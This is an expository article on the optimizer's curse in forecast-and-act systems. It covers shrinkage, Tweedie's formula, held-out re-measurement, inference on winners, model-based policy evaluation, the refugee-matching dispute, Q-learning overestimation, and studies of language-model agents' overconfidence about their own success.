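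The best response can be a poor rule when the guarantees are weaker. Suppose the operator in the two-option example knows only that each option's forecast is calibrated on its own. Option 1's true chance of success could then be 20% when option 2's forecast is 50%, and 100% when option 2's forecast is 70%. Taking the option with the higher forecast would then succeed only 45% of the time. Always taking the same option guarantees 60%, and no rule guarantees more, so a cautious operator should ignore the ranking.

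Kiyani and colleagues work out the cautious rule for two common situations. Many recalibration methods sort forecasts into bands, such as 50% to 60%, and adjust them to be right on average within each band. Under the cautious rule, the decision maker then acts on the band's average instead of the individual forecast. If there is only one band, the decision maker takes the same action every time.

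The other situation involves models trained to minimize squared error, whose errors are typically uncorrelated with their forecasts. The cautious rule computes the least favourable true average consistent with that property and acts on it. One test used bike-rental data to decide how much capacity to provide each day. On ordinary data, the cautious rule earned an average payoff of 0.463, against 0.474 for the best response. When each rule faced its own worst case, the cautious rule earned 0.410 and the best response 0.393. A test on house prices showed the same pattern.

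Giving up about 2% on ordinary days to gain about 4% in the worst case is worthwhile protection, but only while the calibration guarantee holds. Calibration measured on past data can fail when conditions change or when someone optimizes a policy against the forecasting model, so the operator has to keep checking it while the system runs.

### How well language-model agents predict their own success

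Many forecasters are miscalibrated even before selection. Researchers have measured this miscalibration in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. An automated system that chooses its own tasks might rank them by the agent's stated chance of success.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. In another version, the researchers prompted this copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

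| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after the work | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the forecasts are far too high, and they also rank the tasks poorly. The AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, although they had more information by then. The decline could be chance, since 100 tasks leave wide margins of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

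A loop that picked the task with the highest of these forecasts would be similar to the ten-events example. Its picks would succeed only slightly more often than random tasks, but their forecast chance of success would be higher than average. Kaddour and colleagues averaged over all the tasks, so their figures show overconfidence without any selection. The gap between forecast and actual success is probably larger for a loop's picks, except where the forecasts are already close to 100%.

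Recalibration can fix the level of the forecasts but not their ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting a curve from stated to actual success rates reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the forecasts separate successes from failures so weakly that, once calibrated, they must all lie close to the overall success rate of 35%, which makes them little help in choosing between tasks. For the other two models, the bug search lowered forecasts more for failures than for successes, so it may have added information, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

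Comparing forecasts from several models doesn't solve the problem. Before work began on each task, three models predicted whether it would succeed. All three predictions matched in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks and found that every model was overconfident. They then offered each model contracts that it could accept or decline, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each run had nine contracts, and the model could see the results of those it had already accepted. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would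 earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious. Its forecasts became only somewhat less inflated, and they got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so the poor results came from the forecasts and not from the decision rule.

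Forecasts didn't reliably improve as models gained information during a task. Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a forecast after every command on a set of longer tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average forecast fell to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%. The difference may be because the studies used different models and tasks, and in one of them a separate copy of the model judged the work. The drop in Opus 4.5's forecasts did little to distinguish successes from failures, because it was similar for both.

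An agent's results on earlier tasks seem to be a better guide to whether it succeeded than its stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the confidence agents state after a task with a score based on stored experience of earlier tasks. On AppWorld, where failed attempts often show no obvious sign of failure, the average AUROC across four models was 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.86 for the experience-based score. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks successes above failures, so even the experience-based score could overstate the probability of success.

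Comparisons between such studies depend on how each defines success and collects its forecasts. *MarketBench* (2026) asks six models whether they could complete each of 93 programming tasks in one attempt, but takes the results from outside runs in which agents could test and revise their code. This could make the models look less overconfident than they would if the agents had only one attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over many tasks reflects task difficulty as well as foresight. An agent can score well by forecasting a high chance of success on easy tasks, which helps a loop choose between tasks but not decide when to abandon one.

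*Blind Spots* (2026) collects five forecasts per task, averages them, and compares the average with the success rate over repeated attempts. Averaging removes some of the random variation in the forecasts, but a loop that collects only one forecast per option keeps all of it. Its highest forecast will therefore tend to be further above the true chance of success than one would expect from these measurements.

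## Correcting the estimate of the chosen option

The most direct correction replaces each estimate with the average true value of all the options that would get that estimate. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean. Calculating it takes a prior, a distribution that describes the true values of the options before anyone has measured them. If the prior is normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation s, then

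E[μ | V] = (τ² × V + s² × μ₀) / (τ² + s²)

The corrected estimate lies between the original estimate V and the typical value μ₀, and is closer to μ₀ when there is more noise. In the running example, this correction, called shrinkage, halves every estimate, which lowers the winning forecast from 2.18 to the true average of 1.09.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that builds on Smith and Winkler, proves that posterior means do not overstate the chosen option's value on average if they take the whole list of estimates into account. They then meet the condition for staying calibrated after selection. The post also shows that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean yields at least as much on average as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate, because an option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data.

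### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can change which option ranks first only when the options differ in noise or prior. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with noise of 2, and another has an estimate of 2 with noise of 0.5. Under the prior of the running example, the first shrinks to 0.6 and the second to 1.6, so the second is the better choice.

Different priors can also change which option ranks first. Suppose two options have estimates of 2.0 and 1.6, both with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The first option comes from a group whose true values average 0, and the second from a group whose true values average 1. If the true values in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the posterior means are 1.0 and 1.3, so the second option ranks first.

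We can calculate the gain from better choices for a loop that always chooses between two options, one with noise of 0.5 and one with noise of 2, both with the prior from the running example.

| The loop ranks by | Average stated value of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Posterior mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Here shrinkage removes an overstatement of 0.68 and also increases what the loop delivers by a quarter.

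When options share influences, the correction needs to use all the estimates on the list. If the ten true values in the running example share half their variance, halving each estimate gives an average forecast of 0.94 for the chosen option, but its true value averages 0.63. The posterior mean given all ten estimates is about 0.85 times the average of the list, plus one third of the option's lead over that average. For the chosen option, this averages 0.63, which matches the average true value. Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical prior, which similarly shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the estimates on the list.

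### Estimating the prior from the log

Operators rarely know the prior, but once a loop has run for a while, they can use empirical Bayes methods to estimate it from the log of past estimates. In the running example, the logged estimates have a variance of about 2. If the operator knows that the noise has a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1.

The log has to include the estimates of rejected options. The winning estimates alone have a variance of about 0.69, which is less than the variance of the noise, so subtracting the noise variance would give a negative variance for the true values.

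Tweedie's formula avoids estimating the prior altogether. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, presents it as a simple correction for the largest of many estimates, and notes that Robbins first reported it in 1956. For normal noise, it is

E[μ | V] = V + s² × (slope of log f at V)

where f is the density of all the estimates. If f is falling at V, smaller estimates are more common than larger ones in that area, so V is more likely to be a smaller value that noise pushed up, and the formula lowers it. In the running example the slope is −V/2, which gives V/2 again.

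The choice of formula matters more when the true values don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose 90% of options are worth 0, 10% are worth 4, and the noise is 1. The table compares the correct average with the result of the normal shrinkage formula, which uses the right mean (0.4) and variance (1.44) for the true values.

| Estimate | Average true value (Tweedie) | Normal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
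| 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 2.52 |

Normal shrinkage leaves estimates too high for mediocre options and too low for excellent ones. An estimate of 3 should even go up, because it most likely belongs to an option worth 4.

Tweedie's formula needs the slope of the density at the top of the range, where data are scarcest. After 250 cycles, the running example has produced 2,500 estimates, of which only about 42 exceed 3. An operator who fits a smooth curve to the log will get a usable slope near the middle of the range but an unreliable one for the options the loop acts on.

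### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

A Bayesian who picks the option with the highest posterior mean may not need to correct the estimate for that selection, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. Someone who has seen all ten estimates already knows that the seventh is the highest, so being told this can't change what they should believe about the seventh option. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, trace this argument to a 1994 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

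This argument seems to fail when the prior is extremely wide, because posterior means are then almost identical to raw estimates, which are too high for the chosen option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes and resolves this puzzle. If the true values were that widely spread, noise would almost never decide which option wins, so the chosen option's estimate would need almost no correction. If they are less spread out, the prior is wrong and the argument doesn't apply.

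In the running example, suppose the operator believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. The system then multiplies estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5. It forecasts 1.74 for picks worth 1.09, so 60% of the original overstatement remains. Believing the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1 has the same effect. If the operator instead assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast is only 0.44, which is too low by as much as the 1.74 forecast was too high.

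The argument also depends on how the options and data arise. Mudd and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a company tests many different product changes, launches those that pass a fixed criterion, and estimates the effects of the launched ones. The analyst does not need to adjust for selection, because each launched change is a fresh draw from the prior with its own data. In the second, the company tests a single change several times and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed. The analyst has to adjust for selection in this case, because all the tests measure the same true effect and the discarded ones contained evidence about it.

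A third problem arises when the choice uses information that the posterior leaves out. Mudd and colleagues simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but estimates revenue from the revenue data alone. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage lowered the revenue estimates too much because it didn't use the favorable click data.

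Dawid's argument is sound, but it lets the operator of an automated system ignore selection only if the prior and the error model are right. Having to worry about these instead of selection is often an improvement, since a log of estimates and results can be used to check both.

### A test on repeated experiments

Mudd and colleagues at Meta designed their "hybrid" shrinkage for cases in which the normal prior is wrong. It widens the prior for options with extreme estimates. When the prior mean is zero, it replaces the prior variance τ² with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the estimate. With τ and s both equal to 1, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.33, an estimate of 3 to 2.14, and an estimate of 10 only to 9.62. Ordinary shrinkage would give 0.5, 1.5 and 5.

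Hybrid shrinkage therefore leaves really outstanding results almost unchanged. This makes it less accurate when the normal prior is right. In the running example, options with an estimate of 3 are worth 1.5, but hybrid shrinkage would only reduce the estimate to 2.14. In the paper's simulations, ordinary shrinkage was best when its prior was correct, but could do worse than no correction when a few options had very large effects. Hybrid shrinkage did better than no correction across the range of effect sizes tested.

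The real-world test used 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, the second time on new users or advertisers. Mudd and colleagues corrected each experiment's first result and compared it with the second.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error against the repeat (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Ordinary shrinkage lowered the winners' estimates too much, which suggests that Meta's experiments include a few unusually large effects. The true improvement may be larger, because the repeats are noisy too and no correction can remove that part of the error. But the paper gives no margin of error for the differences, and the method's developers tested it on their own company's data.

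### Measuring the winner again

New data can correct the estimate without a prior. Suppose the system has two unbiased estimates, A and B, of each option's value, with independent errors. It picks the option with the highest A and reports that option's B. The errors in B did not affect the choice, so B is still right on average for the chosen option.

How much gain is lost by this correction depends on where B comes from. Suppose each estimate in the running example averages the responses of 100 users. If the operator splits them into two groups of 50, the noise variance of each group's average is twice as large. Options chosen using only one group are worth 0.89 on average instead of 1.09, an 18% loss in exchange for an unbiased forecast.

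Choosing with all the data and then measuring only the winner again is usually better. With ten options, this takes 100 new users beyond the original 1,000 and makes the choice no worse. The operator should then report the new estimate alone or combine it with the old one through a prior. A plain average of the two would bring back half the overstatement. The operator must also not use the held-out data for later choices, because any data used to pick an option become part of the selection set.

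When new data aren't available, cross-fitting makes better use of the existing data. The two halves swap roles, and the analyst averages the two held-out estimates. Berman and colleagues compared this with several other corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting was best at removing the overstatement when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed widely. The uncorrected ranking also had the lowest regret whenever the options differed at all, so a company that only wants to pick the best version should use all its data to rank them.

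Berman and colleagues also point out that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A company testing a new version against a well-tested default may get a corrected estimate that is right on average but too imprecise to show whether the new version is better.

Splitting the data can make a decision look worse than it is. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, chose portfolios of 40 assets from 100 observations. Scoring the portfolios on the same 100 observations made them look too good. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which chooses on four fifths of the data and scores on the remaining fifth, then repeats this for each fifth. This made the portfolios look too bad because each choice was based on less data. Their own correction, which estimates the bias mathematically and subtracts it, came close to the true performance. It requires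 only one optimization, but the analyst needs to know the cost function and the decision rule well enough to derive it.

### Correcting for the win itself

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) presents another way to correct the winning estimate, without a prior or new data. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2024. The method starts from the fact that an option's estimate is distributed differently when that option wins.

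With independent normal noise, the option wins only if its estimate is higher than the runner-up's. Among those cases, its estimate follows a normal distribution from which everything below the runner-up's estimate is missing. The correction finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be exactly in the middle of this cut-off distribution, with half of the possible winning estimates above it and half below. The result is too high as often as it is too low, a property known as median-unbiasedness. If the noise is 1 and the winner has an estimate of 3, the calculation gives:

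| Estimate of the runner-up | Corrected estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.97 |
| 2.0 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.8 | −0.30 |

This correction leaves a clear winner's estimate nearly unchanged but can remove all of a narrow winner's, because a small lead is what one would expect if noise had barely lifted a poor option over the cut-off. In the running example, shrinkage would give 1.5 in all four rows. The two methods disagree because shrinkage uses information about what typical options are worth, while this correction treats every true value as possible and uses only the other estimates.

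The confidence intervals that come with this correction can be very wide when the top estimates are close. A cruder alternative is to widen the ordinary intervals so that together they cover the true values of all the options. For ten options with independent noise, a 95% interval then extends 2.80 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid gives up part of the guarantee. It covers the true value 95% of the time averaged over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each option that might win.

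The hybrid also has practical limits. It requires normal errors whose variances and correlations the analyst knows or can estimate, and its interval stays wider than an ordinary one even when the winner is far ahead (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than resampling methods but too cautious.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate their methods with job-training programs selected for their estimated effect on earnings and neighborhoods selected for their estimated economic opportunity. The methods seem well suited to one-off choices like these, which have large consequences. A loop with thousands of comparable past options can usually do better with shrinkage, because shrinkage uses the information about typical values in the loop's log and their methods do not.

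### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

Some systems rank options by a cautious figure instead of a best guess. They subtract a multiple of the noise from each estimate and choose the option with the highest result:

lower bound = V − k × s

With k = 1.64 and normal noise, the true value of any given option is above its bound 95% of the time. This doesn't hold for the option the system picks. If ten options are equally good and have the same noise, the highest bound is above the true value in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of cycles. Reducing that to 5% requires raising k to 2.57.

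When all the estimates are equally noisy, ranking by the bounds gives the same order as ranking by the raw estimates. When the noise differs, ranking by the bounds favors options with precise estimates, sometimes too much. In the two-option loop above, ranking by the 95% bound delivers an average of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for raw estimates and 0.40 for posterior means. It picks the precisely measured option 84% of the time, often when that option's estimate is negative. The winning bound averages −0.61, which is far too low to use as a forecast.

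These results assume a known prior and accurate noise figures, and under those conditions posterior means are optimal. A lower bound makes more sense when large losses are worse than missed gains, or when some estimates are known to be unreliable but it is unclear what to shrink them towards. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) cites several learning algorithms that maximize such a bound, and others that penalize rules for departing too far from past practice.

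### When the forecasting model itself is wrong

Bastani and colleagues also make the most serious objection to correcting estimates after the fact, which is that most corrections treat the error in each estimate as noise that averages to zero. This assumption is reasonable when a company averages the responses to each of ten versions of a web page. It is much less reasonable when a statistical model forecasts how a particular person will respond to a particular treatment, because the model can be wrong about some combinations of person and treatment however much data it has.

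Researchers often fit such a model to past data and use it to design a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each case. They then use a model, often the same one, to forecast how well the policy would have done. Bastani and colleagues call this model-based evaluation and looked for it in papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. They found 875 papers with a keyword search, narrowed them to 111 with a language model, and read the full texts to identify 55 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those 53 evaluated the policy with the same fitted model that had produced it.

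Many of the papers defended the practice by arguing that the model was accurate (25 papers), that its results were stable across subsets of the data (19), or that it was well calibrated (7). Four set aside some of the data and used it to fit a separate model for the evaluation. Bastani and colleagues built two examples to show that none of these defenses is enough.

In the first, someone chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at t = 0.99, and then drops steeply to 0 at t = 1. The past data are ideal, with an unlimited number of observations, random treatment levels and no noise. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin by least squares. The slope of that line is the average of t × payoff divided by the average of t²:

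slope = ((1 + 0.99)/6) / (1/3) = 0.995

The line fits very well, explaining 96% of the variation in payoffs. According to the line, the best treatment is t = 1, with a payoff of 0.995. The actual payoff at t = 1 is zero, but an available treatment right beside it has a payoff of 1.

Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second sample produces the same line and the same wrong prediction. The earlier result about held-out estimates doesn't apply here, because it required the second estimate to be unbiased for the chosen option, and a second fitted line is biased. A second measurement would be unbiased, and a single trial at t = 1 would be enough to reveal the error.

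This model is calibrated only in a loose sense. Among the top tenth of treatment levels, forecasts average 0.945 and payoffs average 0.909, so a reliability diagram with ten bands would look acceptable. Strict calibration requires forecasts to match average payoffs at every forecast level, and the forecast of 0.995 is off by 0.995. The usual checks of calibration can therefore miss the error. The example does not settle whether strictly calibrated forecasts could fail in the same way. Few real models would pass the stricter test, and hardly anyone has enough data to run it.

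In the second example, the model can represent the truth, unlike the straight line in the first. Refugees go to location A or B, and their outcomes depend on a personal characteristic x but not on the location. In the past, nearly all of them went to B. The analyst uses ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. Because almost everyone was in B, it is hard to tell from the data whether x has an effect everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression splits the effect evenly between the two.

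The model then forecasts that people with low x would do better in A, where x seems to matter only half as much. If the true effect of x is b, sending them to A appears to raise the average outcome by 0.2 × b but actually changes nothing. New data of the same kind would lead to the same split.

Ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage. It gives the posterior mean under a prior in which each coefficient is probably close to zero, and here that prior produces the false gain. The example also shows how much Dawid's condition requires, because a prior that improves predictions for the cases in the data may be badly wrong about the rare cases that an optimizer selects.

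### The dispute over refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in the United States to see how large the problem could be in practice. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues had proposed an algorithm that assigns refugees to the places where a model forecasts the best chance of a job. Their study and later work reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, all from model-based evaluation.

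The simulation copied the published distributions of refugee characteristics and used 43 locations. A person's chance of finding a job depended half on their characteristics and half on the location, with no interaction between the two. Since every location had a fixed number of places, reassigning people could change who found work but not the expected number employed, so the true gain from any assignment was zero.

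Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place 1,000 others. The apparent gain was around 60% with the algorithm and evaluation method of the 2018 study, and smaller with two other types of model. Evaluating the assignments with models fitted to resampled data reduced the false gain for some types of model but didn't reliably remove it.

These results show that the evaluation method can indicate large gains when there are none. Bastani and colleagues point out that the results don't show that the gains in the real study were false. They also warn against using the results to rank the three types of model, because the order changed under other simulation settings.

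Inverse probability weighting is a fairer test because it uses actual outcomes. It includes only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. Each is weighted by one over the probability of that placement, so that they represent everyone the algorithm would have sent there. If the past placements were random and the probabilities are right, the test needs no forecasting model. But with 43 locations there are few matches, and someone placed in a location that receives 2% of refugees counts fifty times, so the result is very imprecise.

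Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with estimates of this kind in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The table shows the gain in employment, in percentage points, for the original 2018 data and for a newer set. The combined method corrects the model's forecasts with the outcomes of the matched refugees.

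| Method | Original data (33.7% employed) | Newer data (34.2% employed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Combined | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of assigning refugees, estimating the probabilities and grouping small locations. Across ten versions, inverse probability weighting produced estimated gains of 1.6 to 20.7 points, and the interval excluded zero in six of them. They conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results.

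All ten estimates in the reply are positive, so matching probably does raise employment, although the estimates come from overlapping data and aren't ten separate confirmations. The reply provides much weaker evidence about whether the model-based figure was accurate, because an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is compatible with a true gain close to zero and with one twice as large as the model's forecast. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have been protected because they shrink predictions towards the average, which could make them understate the best matches. That is plausible, but the ridge regression example shows that shrinkage can also have the opposite effect.

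Bastani and colleagues describe this stalemate as typical of problems with a medium amount of data. About 30,000 observations are enough to fit a model that passes the usual checks, but too few to give a precise estimate without a model. People tend to accept the biased estimate because it looks more precise than the unbiased one.

A forecast-and-act loop has one advantage: it observes a real result for every option it takes. Those results are new measurements of the chosen options, made without the forecasting model. It is harder to use the same log to evaluate a different rule for choosing options. Inverse probability weighting works only if past choices involved some chance, and a loop that always takes its top forecast gives every other option a probability of zero. Unless the results of rejected options become known, as they do on a prediction market, the operator has to let the loop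 choose at random in a small share of cycles and record the probabilities it used.

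## What repetition does to the error

When a system repeatedly acts on its best forecast, how its overconfidence changes depends on what each cycle passes on to the next. If nothing carries over, the error per cycle stays the same. If the system builds new estimates from its own earlier winning estimates, the error can grow to many times its original size. If it learns from the options it tries, it will correct many of its overestimates but keep its underestimates. If its actions change the data or the outcomes, the error may no longer be visible in its log.

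### Fresh forecasts in every cycle

In the running example, each cycle brings ten new options with new noise, so the average overstatement is 1.09 in every cycle. The total overstatement grows in proportion to the number of cycles, while the part due to chance grows only with the square root of that number.

| Cycles | Average total overstatement | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
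| 10 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 272 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,088 | 26 |

Repetition makes this error more expensive and easier to detect, but the forecasts are no more overconfident than they were at the start.

This depends on the noise being new each time. If the system estimates the ten options once and then chooses the top one for 250 cycles without checking the results, the total overstatement still averages 272, but its standard deviation is about 205 because the same noise is counted 250 times. About one such run in eleven delivers more than was forecast, and an unlucky run can fall short by more than 500. A flaw in the forecasting model that always favors the same kind of option has a similar effect. A real operator would presumably check the results, and the system would then learn from them.

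### Estimates built on earlier estimates

The clearest case of an error that feeds on itself comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the system stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it observes the reward r and the next situation s′, and moves the stored estimate towards

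r + γ × (highest Q in s′)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The highest Q stands in for everything that will happen after the next step. It is also the winner on a list of noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high, and the update copies the error into the estimate for the earlier situation.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the error is. Suppose that n actions are available in s′, that all of them are truly worth the same, and that each stored estimate has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. The highest of n such errors lies, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up the range, which puts it at

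−ε + 2ε × n/(n + 1) = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The update then multiplies this by the discount factor γ. With three actions, errors between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, one update adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

So far this is the ordinary optimizer's curse, slightly reduced by the discount. But suppose the estimates in s′ are already too high by b on average, because earlier updates inflated them. The new estimate is then too high by

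0.9 × (b + 0.5) = 0.9b + 0.45

Starting from zero, the bias goes to 0.45, then 0.86, then 1.22, and levels off at 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. This is nine times the bias of 0.5 that a loop with fresh forecasts would have in every cycle. A discount factor closer to 1 lets the system look further ahead but raises the limit of the bias, to 9.5 for a factor of 0.95 and 49.5 for 0.99.

These figures are a worst case. They apply only when every situation offers several equally good actions and every update brings new errors. Thrun and Schwartz expected close to the full bias in robot navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good positions, and much less in board games, where few moves are good.

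If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the system would still choose correctly. Thrun and Schwartz therefore asked when overestimation leads to wrong choices. In their analysis, the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal, so the true values rise step by step along the best route. When the route is long, neighboring values differ very little, and a small overestimate can make an earlier position look better than a later one. For a route of 60 steps with five possible actions at each step, they calculated that learning should fail unless the errors stay below 0.0094, or about 1% of the reward.

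One experiment tested this with a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle. With the most successful of six methods for storing the estimates, the robot learned well at moderate discount factors but did not learn at all at 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no route could earn more than 1.

The bias can arise even when rewards aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives an example in which a system has the exact values of ten actions in a sample of situations and fits a curve through each action's values. Between the sampled points, the curves differ from the true values in different ways, and the highest of the ten is often above the true value. Any source of inaccuracy can cause the bias as long as the errors differ between actions.

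### Double Q-learning and its opposite bias

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and training them on separate experiences. To update A, the system uses A to find the best action in the next situation but takes that action's value from B. To update B, it does the reverse. This is the held-out estimate described earlier, built into every step of learning.

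One of his tests was roulette. The system could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave for a payoff of $0. Because the best move after any bet is to leave, a bet is worth about −$0.05. The system updated its estimate for every action in each round. After 100,000 rounds, ordinary Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, they were still between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

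In a second test, on a small grid where every step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, double Q-learning again collected much more reward. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate for the starting square was hardly more accurate than ordinary Q-learning's. As in the running example, better choices did not come with accurate estimates.

Van Hasselt proved that the remedy has the opposite bias. B's estimate is right on average for the action that A picks, but A sometimes picks the wrong action, so on average the estimate is lower than the best action's value. The shortfall equals the average regret, which is 0.45 in the running example. When all the actions are equally good, both the regret and the bias are zero. Otherwise, the underestimates can also accumulate from one update to the next.

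Later methods try to balance the two errors. Maxmin Q-learning, which *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) describes, keeps several estimates of each action, takes the lowest for each, and then picks the action for which this figure is highest. With three equally good actions and errors between −1 and 1, the average bias before discounting is as follows:

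| Estimates kept per action | Bias in one step | Limit after many updates (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.50 | +4.5 |
| 2 | +0.09 | +0.8 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −1.4 |

The right number of estimates varies from case to case, because the bias also depends on how many actions there are and how noisy the estimates are.

With large neural networks, the two sets of estimates are seldom independent. Double DQN, the common version of the method, takes the second set from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) concludes that Double DQN only partly removes the bias.

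A forecast-and-act loop has the same structure whenever it values an option by forecasting what it will do afterwards. A trading program might value a contract by the best sale price it forecasts, or a planning system might value a pilot project by its most promising follow-up. If the system then trains on those values, it treats its own forecasts as results. Systems that modify themselves can do something similar when they evaluate changes by their own scores.

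Thrun and Schwartz suggested limiting the accumulation of bias by relying more on rewards that the system has actually received. In the three-action example, the system could record the rewards from five steps, following its own top choices, before adding the highest stored estimate. The bias would then level off at 0.72 instead of 4.5, because the system discounts that estimate five times before adding it. With ten steps, the limit would be 0.27. However, longer records of real rewards are noisier.

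### Learning only from the options tried

Many loops do learn from results, but only from the results of the options they take. Consider two options that are both truly worth 0, with noise of 1. The system tries each once and then tries the one with the higher result again. After three tries, whether its records are too high or too low depends on which record one looks at:

| Record | Average error |
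|---|---|
| Leader's result when the system picks it | +0.56 |
| Leader's average after the second try | +0.28 |
| Result of the option that the system didn't try again | −0.56 |
| Final average of either option, over all runs | −0.14 |
| Higher of the two final averages | +0.35 |

With two equal options, the leader's first result is too high by 0.56 on average. Its second result is unbiased, so the error in its average halves to 0.28. The other option isn't tried again, so its average stays 0.56 too low. Each option leads in half of the runs, so the expected error in its final average is (0.28 − 0.56)/2 = −0.14.

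Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that every option's average result is, on average, too low or at best correct under two fairly natural conditions. The system must be at least as likely to pick an option after a better record as after a worse one of the same length. And when it passes over an option, the details of that option's record must not affect which of the others it picks. With successes and failures instead of normal noise, two options that each succeed half the time show average success rates of 44% after three tries in total.

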